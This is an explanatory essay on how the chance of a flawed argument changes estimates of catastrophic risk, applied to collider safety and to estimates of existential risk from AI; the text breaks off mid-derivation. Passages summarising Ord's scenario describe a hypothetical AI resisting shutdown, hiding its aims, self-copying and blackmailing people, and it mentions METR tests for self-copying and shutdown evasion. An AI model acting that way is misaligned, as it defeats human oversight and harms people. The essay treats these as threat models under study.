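# The model-error argument and estimates of existential risk from AI

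## How the chance of a flawed argument changes a risk estimate

The model-error argument concerns very small probabilities. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) set it out when a new particle collider near Geneva was about to start work and some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. The *Journal of Risk Research* published the paper in 2010. Suppose researchers calculate in a technical report that some catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Ord and colleagues call it naive for a reader to adopt that figure, because the chance that the researchers made a serious mistake may well be far larger than one in a billion.

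The same question arises for artificial intelligence, where the outcome is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also counts gradual, permanent disempowerment, even if no sudden disaster comes first. "P(doom)" is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or something comparably bad. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of about 10 to 25 percent in interviews. Such figures are hard to compare because the people who quote them often have different outcomes and time spans in mind.

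Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The report supplies the stated estimate, P(X|A), which is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader wants the overall probability, P(X). Either the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway, or the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens. These two cases cannot both occur and there is no third, so their probabilities add up:

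P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

Here P(¬A) is the chance that the argument fails, and P(X|¬A) is the risk if it does. A flaw in a safety argument removes one reason for thinking something is safe, but it does not show that the thing is dangerous. P(X|¬A) is therefore the risk a sensible person would estimate without that reason.

In the paper's example, a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so Ord and colleagues give it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and they assume that the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand probability if it were. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the overall probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it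 comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same correction applies to an estimate of zero, because the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, P(X|A), can be zero while the overall probability, P(X), is above zero.

Rearranging the formula shows that the correction equals P(¬A) × (P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)). The table keeps P(¬A) and P(X|¬A) at the example's value of one in a thousand and varies only the stated estimate, P(X|A). The first row comes from the paper, and the others are illustrations.

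| Stated estimate | Overall probability | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million | a thousand times higher |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million | twice as high |
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a thousand | none |
| 10 percent | 9.99 percent | very slightly lower |

Ord and colleagues point out that an extra thousandth of a percentage point doubles an estimate of 0.001 percent but only raises 10 percent to 10.001 percent. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, a 10 percent estimate can only move to between 9.99 and 10.09 percent, whatever the value of P(X|¬A), the risk if the argument is flawed. This range is narrow because a flaw is unlikely. If an argument for 10 percent had an even chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case were 1 percent (both numbers are invented), the overall probability would be 5.5 percent.

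Ord and colleagues accept that, for risks in general, doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it, and they note that the correction lowers extremely high estimates. But when the stated estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so the correction is likely to raise it.

### Theory, model and calculation

Take the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth. Astronomers start from a theory, either Newtonian mechanics or general relativity. They use it to build a model, which contains the asteroid's position, speed and mass and leaves other things out, perhaps the pull of the other planets. Then they calculate. The argument is sound only if the theory and the model are adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose, and the arithmetic is right. With T, M and C for these conditions:

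P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The last factor stands alone because a slip in arithmetic does not depend on whether the physics was any good.

Each kind of failure has well-known examples. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and heat conduction to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. His theory was at fault because nobody then knew of radioactive decay, which supplies extra heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb had the right theory but left a reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

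Uncertainty about a parameter is a milder problem than a flaw in the argument. If astronomers know an asteroid's speed only to within some range, they can run the model across that range and publish the spread of answers. But every answer comes from the same equations. If the equations are wrong, or somebody mistyped one, the truth may lie well outside the spread, and assuming the worst-case speed will not help.

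To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues begin with retractions. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal got the scrutiny of the top ones. Since many flawed papers are never retracted, they treat this as a lower bound and call their own figure of one in a thousand rather optimistic. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports far higher figures from an AI checker run on 2,500 published AI papers. The checker found at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24 to 36 percent of papers, depending on the venue. These percentages are not failure rates for arguments, because a "substantive" mistake might only confuse a reader, and human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 findings they examined. On the other hand, the checker caught only 60 percent of the errors that the researchers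 planted as a test, and they had told it to ignore choices of experimental design, where a bad model would often show.

### The collider safety reports

The paper's main test case is particle physics. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in New York State, smashes gold nuclei together. Before it started, critics worried that it might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might absorb ordinary nuclei until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter.

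In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) used cosmic rays to set an upper limit on that risk. Cosmic rays sometimes collide head-on in space, much as nuclei do in a collider. If these collisions made dangerous strangelets, the strangelets would slow to a stop, end up inside new stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From this rate, they derived a limit on the chance per collision, which implies a risk of less than two in a billion for a year of running the collider.

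Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in that reasoning. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or roughly 0.3 percent. The probability of disaster also depends on P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, but the chance of error alone is more than a million times the limit that the 30 steps produce.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the safety review for Brookhaven by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, describes a gap in the supernova argument. A strangelet that lived for a little over a ten-millionth of a second would decay in space before it reached a star, but might last long enough to do harm in a laboratory. The reviewers were not very concerned, because disaster required four separate conditions, each of them unlikely. They also thought that no limit can survive if critics may assume arbitrarily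 bad physics. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found a clearer mistake. Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run the machine for 500 million years, but at a risk of two in a billion a year, running it that long would more likely than not destroy the Earth.

After RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out another flaw in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Physicists had long been reassured by the Earth's survival under billions of years of cosmic rays, but observers will always find themselves on a planet that has survived, however often planets are destroyed. The survival of other planets and old stars is still evidence against strangelets and black holes. It isn't evidence against a collapse of the vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light and reach us without warning. Tegmark and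 Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation to set a new limit on the risk. They reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, whereas ours formed late. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues treat the gap as repaired, though they warn that the repair relies on further assumptions. Adrian Kent did not think it was repaired. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, he argues that if catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late has the same chance of lasting until observers appear as one that formed early, so the formation date is no evidence of the rate. In 2015 Kent also corrected his own 2003 paper, where he had doubled one of the Brookhaven figures.

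Nobody in this exchange showed that RHIC was dangerous. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, says that the possible flaws do not affect the theoretical case against strangelets. So P(¬A), the probability that the argument from astronomical limits was flawed, was plainly not negligible, but P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if it was flawed, could still be very small.

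### Independent arguments

A second argument shrinks the correction, because the estimate loses its support only if both arguments fail. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the risk in that case is again one in a thousand, the correction drops from one in a million to one in a billion.

Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), arrived at this kind of case in stages. In 1999, physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC could do so under certain assumptions. A 2003 report then relied on Hawking radiation, the process by which tiny black holes should evaporate, though no experiment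 had confirmed it.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) supports its case with more arguments. Any microscopic black hole should decay almost at once. If some did not, most would carry an electric charge, and charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would have been building up inside the Earth and the Sun for billions of years with no visible effect. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed the white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers still observe.

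Strictly independent arguments are hard to find. Kent notes that the astronomical limits rest partly on theory, so an error in the theory could undermine both arguments. The value of the second argument depends on how likely it is to fail when the first has failed. For black holes, this is less likely than it appears, because the process that would strip a black hole of its charge relies on principles very similar to those behind Hawking radiation. If those principles are wrong and the black hole does not evaporate, it probably keeps its charge, and the second argument applies.

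Ord and colleagues admired the layered case but did not think it was enough. Suppose 6.5 billion lives are at stake and expected deaths must stay below 1,000 (their illustrative limit). Even if the argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, P(X|¬A), would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they saw no argument for a figure that low.

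Extra reviewers help much as extra arguments do, up to a point. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. The gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found was also an omission.

### The argument applied to itself

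Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument, like any other, may be flawed, and they calculate how this would change the estimate. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take a report's figure at face value. The estimate in the one-in-a-billion example then becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is ten times lower than their own answer but still a hundred times higher than the report's.

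The reply works because the two answers are so far apart that the larger one makes up most of the combined estimate even when it gets little weight. A reader would have to be about 99.9 percent sure that the model-error argument is wrong to bring the estimate back down to two in a billion. But the reply doesn't justify the numbers that go into the formula. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a billion whether or not the report is sound will make no correction.

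### What the formula requires for AI

Applying the formula to an AI estimate requires identifying the argument that A stands for. Some estimates rest on an explicit argument. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) works through a list of premises, and in a note from May 2022 he puts the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10 percent. But many figures are closer to the kind *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes, which are imprecise, contested, and drawn from experts' qualitative judgement. If a forecaster has already allowed for being wrong, the number is already an estimate of P(X), and correcting it again would count the same doubt twice.

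The next step is to estimate how often arguments like this one fail, but AI has no long record to consult. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes that gathering even indirect evidence typically requires somebody to build powerful AI, which adds to the risk if the risk is real. Long arguments also have more places to fail. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied part of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to deploy. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95 percent confidence in that part required 99.3 percent confidence in each component. They doubt that developers can reach that level when the judgements concern the future.

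The hardest input to estimate is P(X|¬A), the risk if the argument fails. If one safety argument for a collider fails, physicists can still rely on well-tested physics, which leads most of them to the same low estimate. AI researchers have no such common ground. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports two camps among them, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The first camp will assign P(X|¬A) a low value and the second a high one, and the formula can't determine which is right.

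## Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate and the reply to claims of negligible risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), published twelve years after the collider paper, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" in the next hundred years at about one in ten. That is more than half of the one in six he gave for all risks together. Unaligned AI is, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with humanity's. Ord helped write the model-error argument, but he did not use it to get this number.

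### How Ord reached one in ten

Ord assumes about a one-in-two chance that somebody will build AI agents in the coming century that can outperform humans at almost every task, which he takes to be the overall view of AI experts. Dividing his one-in-ten estimate by that chance gives a risk of about one in five if such agents are built.

The even odds draw on a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an excerpt from the book in Nautilus (2020), Ord reports that the researchers on average gave a 50 percent chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Their answers depended heavily on the wording. According to a footnote in the book, the date was 2138 for those asked about all occupations instead of all tasks.

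In the same survey, 70 percent of respondents agreed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's broad argument that advanced AI with the wrong values might pose a risk, and half thought the chance of an "extremely bad" long-term outcome, such as human extinction, was at least 5 percent. If 5 percent is the risk once such AI exists, multiplying by one half gives 2.5 percent, a quarter of Ord's figure.

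The rest is Ord's own judgement about how hard AI would be to control. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect reward, and nobody knows how to put all human values into that reward. An agent collects no reward once humans switch it off, so a capable enough agent would have a reason to resist shutdown, gather resources and hide what it was doing until people could no longer stop it. Ord does not calculate the one in five from these considerations. He says in the book that his numbers also reflect things he knows but could not fit into a few pages, so a reader can't reconstruct the figure from the text.

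Ord adds that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Michael Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), found this range surprisingly precise for such a subject. One reader suggested that the factor of three reflects rounding, since Ord rounded most of his figures to a power of ten, and on a logarithmic scale the halfway point between two adjacent powers is a factor of √10, or about 3.2, from each. Aird was also unsure what the AI estimate covers. Ord writes mostly about an AI system seizing control, but he also mentions a slow handover of power and deliberate misuse. If the one in ten leaves those out, his total for AI should be higher.

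The timelines date from 2020, when Ord wrote that even those who urged caution thought such AI was decades away. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, he gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, which he defined as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. The two definitions differ, but someone with that median can hardly still put the chance of such AI arriving this century at only one in two. If the one in five stayed the same, the product would rise from one in ten towards one in five.

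Ord has been vaguer about the number itself. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said that none of his figures had "moved that far" and that the news on AI was mixed. He said language models were not inherently agents, so the book's main scenario didn't directly apply to them, and they had learned a great deal about human values from text. But the largest companies in the world were now racing each other. By November 2025, in the podcast *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he thought reinforcement learning had made the models more like agents again. He called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative now" and AI the largest risk at present, but gave no new figure.

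### Where the book uses model error

*The Precipice* contains model-error reasoning in its pages on nuclear weapons. Ord remarks that the bomb scientists got one of two major thermonuclear calculations right and the other wrong, and that nobody should stake humanity's future on that level of reliability. On AI, he argues directly for a large estimate rather than taking somebody's tiny one and correcting it for possible flaws. It is mostly his readers who have applied that correction to AI.

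Ord concedes that the AI case is "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book", but adds that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one, such as the risk from asteroids. In a hypothetical example, if the whole AI case has only a 1 percent chance of being right, and the risk would be 10 percent if it is, it still contributes a risk of 0.1 percent. That is a thousand times as large as a well-established risk of one in a million.

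Ord also plays down the gap between his one in ten and a sceptic's one in 100, since it would not take much evidence to move a person from one to the other. The odds rise from 1:99 to 1:9, so evidence eleven times more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one would be enough. Moving from one in a million to one in ten would require evidence about 110,000 times more likely in a dangerous world. Ord's remark therefore does not answer people who think the risk is negligible, and the model-error argument addresses their estimates.

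### The argument against negligible estimates

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI scientist Yann LeCun considers any number a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Others do give numbers. In an online discussion of AI risk in 2026, one participant put the chance of human extinction within ten years at one in ten million. The reply to estimates of that size has four steps:

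1. The estimate rests on an argument, for instance that current methods cannot lead to AI capable of taking control.
2. Arguments of this kind fail fairly often, so P(¬A), the chance of argument failure, is not tiny.
3. Without the argument there is no other good reason for a tiny number, so P(X|¬A), the risk if the argument fails, is not tiny either.
4. The overall probability is at least the product of the two, and so it is far higher than the stated estimate.

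The table applies this to a stated estimate of one in a million. All the numbers are illustrations.

| Chance of argument failure | Risk if the argument fails | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2 percent | about 0.1 percent |
| 1 percent | 2 percent | about 0.02 percent |
| 5 percent | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 50 percent | 20 percent | about 10 percent |

In the top row, the risk rises a thousandfold but is still only a hundredth of Ord's estimate. The overall probability is a weighted average of the stated estimate and the risk if the argument fails, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. A person who moves from a negligible estimate to one in ten must therefore already have thought that the risk was at least one in ten without the safety argument, and must have grounds for that belief other than the model-error argument.

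For the second step, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* (2023) uses the example of Trinity, the first atomic bomb test. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it could not, and a later report agreed. Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, recalled a probability of three in a million, but the report gave no probability, and Bethe called ignition "simply impossible". The newsletter replies that Bethe should have been less than certain that the calculations were correct, even though they implied certainty.

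Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Los Alamos, saw the problem before the test. A colleague asked him to check the arithmetic, and he found no mistakes. But he said he couldn't vouch for the formulas describing how oxygen and nitrogen nuclei behave, because nobody had been able to run experiments at the energies involved. The colleague told him to check only the arithmetic, not the physics.

Nine years later, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force, and its fallout gave dozens of people acute radiation sickness. According to the newsletter, Teller designed the bomb and had also co-written the ignition report. This is good evidence that able physicists could get such a calculation wrong, but much weaker evidence about the third step, because an error would have led to disaster only if it was bigger than the report's margin of safety. The Center for AI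 Safety adds that people understand AI far less well than physicists understood nuclear reactions in 1945, and concludes that developers should wait for a lasting consensus that the risk is negligible.

In *The Precipice*, Ord writes that confident denials by eminent scientists are a reason to doubt a new technology, "but not to bet our lives against it", and he gives his own examples of experts who were wrong. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and by Ord's account Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939, and four years later he was running a reactor. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, but he flew in 1903.

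Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) accepts the warning but finds these cases less clear than they look. Rutherford's remark provoked Szilard into looking for a method. The only evidence for Wright's prediction is a speech he gave in 1908. When asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten percent, which might have been a good forecast. (Isidor Rabi, who was there, objected that ten percent is not remote if people may die of it.) A commenter replied that four years before Fermi produced a chain reaction, he still thought one was probably impossible.

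Aird's better point is that people looking for failed forecasts would have found a handful whether experts are right 99 percent of the time or 1 percent. So we can't use these cases to estimate P(¬A). But the argument doesn't depend on a high failure rate. If experts are right 99 percent of the time, the chance of failure is 1 percent, and the risk in the second row of the table is still 200 times the stated estimate.

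The philosopher Richard Chappell reached a similar conclusion in January 2026 without starting from a tiny estimate of the risk. In his "basic argument" for AI safety, he claims that superintelligent AI is only a matter of time, and that nobody can be confident that it is more than ten years away or that humanity would long survive it. He thinks a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance that it arrives within five years. He concludes that a 1 percent chance of such a technology within a decade is a credible risk that calls for urgent investigation and precautions.

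An AI researcher answered that the chance for any given decade is far below 1 percent, because current language models lack abilities that general intelligence requires and something else will have to replace them. Chappell replied that the chance is much higher than average in a decade of startling progress, when a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. Another participant made the model-error argument in everyday words, telling the researcher that his assessment of other people's arguments might be wrong and that he should leave some probability for that.

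Chappell is less definite about what happens afterwards. His claim that "we can't be confident of surviving" is consistent with either a 30 percent or a 1 percent chance of disaster. Multiplying these by his 1 percent chance of arrival gives 0.3 percent and 0.01 percent. Both are well above one in a million, but his premises don't establish which is nearer the truth.

### Pencils and Pascal's mugging

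Any belief about the world might be mistaken, including the belief that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. If a small chance of error is enough to make a risk serious, the argument seems to imply that we shouldn't drop pencils. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter made a milder version of this objection, saying that the Trinity argument goes too far because no empirical claim is ever beyond doubt.

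The answer is in the third row of the table. Suppose a proof that pencils are safe contains a mistake. The risk from dropping a pencil is as small as before, because people never relied on the proof. They have dropped pencils countless times, and nobody has suggested how one could cause a catastrophe. The two sides disagree about whether AI is like the pencil in this respect. There is no such record for AI more capable than humans, and many researchers in the field have described how it might go wrong.

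Critics also suspect that arguments about extinction work like Pascal's mugging, with enormous stakes making up for a negligible probability. In that thought experiment, a stranger demands money and promises an astronomical reward in return. However unlikely the promise, the stranger can always name a reward large enough to make paying look worthwhile.

The philosopher Huw Price addresses the charge in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He grants that a rule against every conceivable disaster would stop people doing almost anything, and says that in practice they must rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. But he thinks the objection hardly applies to AI, where experts' probabilities are far from tiny. This will not persuade someone who considers the risk negligible, since they reject those probabilities. The model-error argument helps Price here, because if it raises a sceptic's own estimate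 from one in a million to one in a thousand, the probability is no longer the kind the mugger relies on.

Price also gives an example of how far apart two estimates of the same risk can be. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches. The engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed for the inquiry put the rate at about 1 in 100.

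### Would clearer knowledge lower the estimate?

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, noticed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Many risks look at first as if they might have a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, but Garfinkel thinks a much clearer understanding would reduce the worry in about nine cases out of ten. Climate researchers can get that understanding from tested models and historical data, while people who study misaligned AI have loose analogies, abstract arguments and experiments on systems that may not resemble future ones. AI may therefore be at the top of their list of worries mainly because nobody has managed to rule out an AI catastrophe.

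Climate change fits the pattern. Ord said in his 2024 talk that much of its existential risk came from the possibility that the planet would warm far more than expected for a given amount of carbon dioxide. For forty years, the estimated likely range for warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change then narrowed it to 2.5 to 4 degrees, which is one of Ord's reasons for thinking that climate risk has gone down.

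Expecting to worry less later is no reason to worry less now, as Garfinkel himself says. Suppose someone puts the risk from AI at 10 percent and thinks there is a nine-in-ten chance that proper analysis would lower their estimate to 1 percent. For these beliefs to be consistent, the possible results must average 10 percent, so in the remaining case the estimate would have to rise to 91 percent (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 91 = 10). Until somebody does the analysis, that person's estimate should stay at 10 percent.

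Garfinkel's remark about starting points is a more serious problem for the reply to negligible estimates. Some people seem to begin near 50 percent and want evidence that AI is safe, while he begins low and wants evidence that it is dangerous. When the arguments are this weak, people stay close to where they began. For AI, a person's estimate of the risk if a safety argument fails, P(X|¬A), will therefore depend largely on their starting point. Two people can agree on every step of the reply and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

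### Fodor's lower estimate

In a critical review of *The Precipice*, James Fodor complains that nobody can check Ord's numbers because Ord never shows how he got them. Fodor breaks the risk into four stages. He gives a 50 percent chance that AI able to outperform humans at essentially everything arrives within a century. He gives 10 percent each to its gaining the power to displace humanity, having a reason to do so, and either causing extinction or keeping permanent control. The product is 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000, which is one two-hundredth of Ord's estimate.

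Ord and Fodor both put the chance that such AI arrives at about even, so they disagree only about what happens afterwards. Fodor's last three stages would each need a probability of about 58 percent, instead of 10 percent, to match Ord's one-in-five estimate of existential catastrophe if such AI arrives.

Fodor argues that intelligence alone does not bring power. Hitler and Stalin were not the most intelligent people of their time, and they rose by using political skill to take over existing governments. Humanity grew powerful by cooperating on ever larger scales, without becoming noticeably cleverer. Ord's scenario partly addresses this objection, because the AI in it spreads into millions of cooperating copies and pays, persuades or blackmails people to act for it.

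On motive, Fodor objects that Ord assumes an AI that maximises reward, whereas people often settle for what is good enough. This objection looks weaker now than it did in the first years of language models, because companies now train them heavily with reinforcement learning. On permanence, Fodor thinks an AI in charge might change its goals over time, though he accepts that this would not help if humanity were already extinct.

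Fodor's calculation is easier to check than Ord's, but it has a weakness. It treats the stages as roughly independent, although an AI strong enough to take power from humanity would probably also be strong enough to keep it. If there is a 10 percent chance that his breakdown is seriously flawed, and the risk in that case is 5 percent (both numbers are invented), the overall probability is about 0.5 percent, which is eleven times his figure and roughly an eighteenth of Ord's.

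Fodor asks readers not to take his numbers very seriously, but even without a correction for model error, the risk he estimates is not negligible. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that could end the species. Fodor's estimate is 5,000 times higher.

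## The superforecasters' 0.38 percent forecast of AI extinction

Fodor made his estimate alone, but in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other sources of existential risk. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent.

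The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is about 1 in 260, far above the one-in-a-billion estimates for which Ord and colleagues devised the model-error argument. It is also five times their forecast for extinction through nuclear war. When the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

The XPT defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, and catastrophe as more than 10 percent of humans dying within a five-year period. The median forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13 percent for superforecasters and 12 percent for AI experts. Neither definition covers a future in which AI permanently takes power but leaves most people alive, which Ord would count as an existential catastrophe. His one-in-ten estimate also runs to 2120, so part of the gap between him and the superforecasters comes from differences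 in the questions.

The tournament ran from June to October in four stages. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts, and the organisers offered bonuses for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. For dates after 2030, waiting for the outcomes would have delayed the bonuses too long, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and the closest predictions scored best. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion few participants had changed their minds and neither side had materially moved the other.

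### Why the superforecasters gave low figures

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, collected the participants' reasons from their teams' summaries. Some doubted that anyone would build sufficiently advanced AI in time, because current methods might stall and enthusiasts had been wrong before. Others thought people would keep AI away from critical systems, regulate it well enough, or fight back.

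Several teams also stressed how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. One pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara. Another doubted that even an AI bent on collecting raw materials would search every small island and jungle village. Participants on the other side answered that an AI would have an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, might improve itself, and might need to succeed only once.

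The remoteness of the Sahara is a good reason to expect some people to survive, a weaker reason to expect fewer than 800 million deaths, and no reason to expect that the survivors would still be in charge.

### The 2023 follow-up

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up project that covered only AI risk. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts. Participants estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

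The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

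The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring the two sides' forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics gave such a finding roughly a 1 percent chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent.

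Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90 percent chance and the median concerned participant 88 percent. They disagreed about what would happen next and how soon. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being.

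### Correcting the forecast

The superforecasters' figure is a median of 88 forecasts that don't rest on a single argument, so applying the formula requires some simplification. Let A mean that the superforecasters' main reasons are sound. If there is a 10 percent chance that they are not, and the risk of extinction would then be the AI experts' 3 percent, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.38 + 0.1 × 3, or about 0.64 percent. This is higher than the superforecasters' 0.38 percent but only about a fifth of the experts' figure.

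An overall extinction risk of 3.7 percent requires roughly a 35 percent chance that the argument behind the superforecasters' forecast fails, and a 10 percent risk of extinction if it does. The case in which the superforecasters are wrong contributes 3.5 of those 3.7 percentage points, so the 10 percent figure needs separate justification.

The superforecasters gave some indication of what they would forecast if one of their reasons failed. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Their median forecast for extinction by 2100 was then 1 percent, compared with 0.225 percent for the same respondents in the tournament. The comparison is rough, because the survey question did not specify AI as the cause, and the superforecasters' median for extinction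 from any cause was already 1 percent. If the risk is 1 percent when the argument fails, and the chance of failure is still 10 percent, the corrected figure is 0.44 percent.

The correction has a much larger effect on the forecasts for earlier dates. The table gives the tournament's medians for AI extinction. The last two columns are illustrations that assume a 10 percent chance of failure and use the experts' median as the risk in that case.

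| Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Corrected forecast | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001 percent | 0.02 percent | 0.0021 percent | 21 times |
| 2050 | 0.03 percent | 1.1 percent | 0.14 percent | 4.6 times |
| 2100 | 0.38 percent | 3 percent | 0.64 percent | 1.7 times |

If the chance of failure is only 1 percent, the forecast for 2030 still triples, and the forecast for 2100 rises by 7 percent. The corrected 2030 forecast is still only about 1 in 48,000.

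### Counting the same doubt twice

A serious objection to this adjustment is that the institute asked for the overall probability, P(X), so a careful forecaster will already have allowed for being wrong. For example, her reasoning might imply a risk of 0.09 percent if it is sound. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is flawed, and that the risk would then be 3 percent, her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.38 percent. Adjusting that estimate for the same possible flaw gives 0.9 × 0.38 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.64 percent, which counts her doubt twice.

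We can't see inside the forecasts, but we can work out how much doubt they have room for. The case in which the argument fails cannot contribute more than the whole forecast, so

P(¬A) ≤ P(X) / P(X|¬A)

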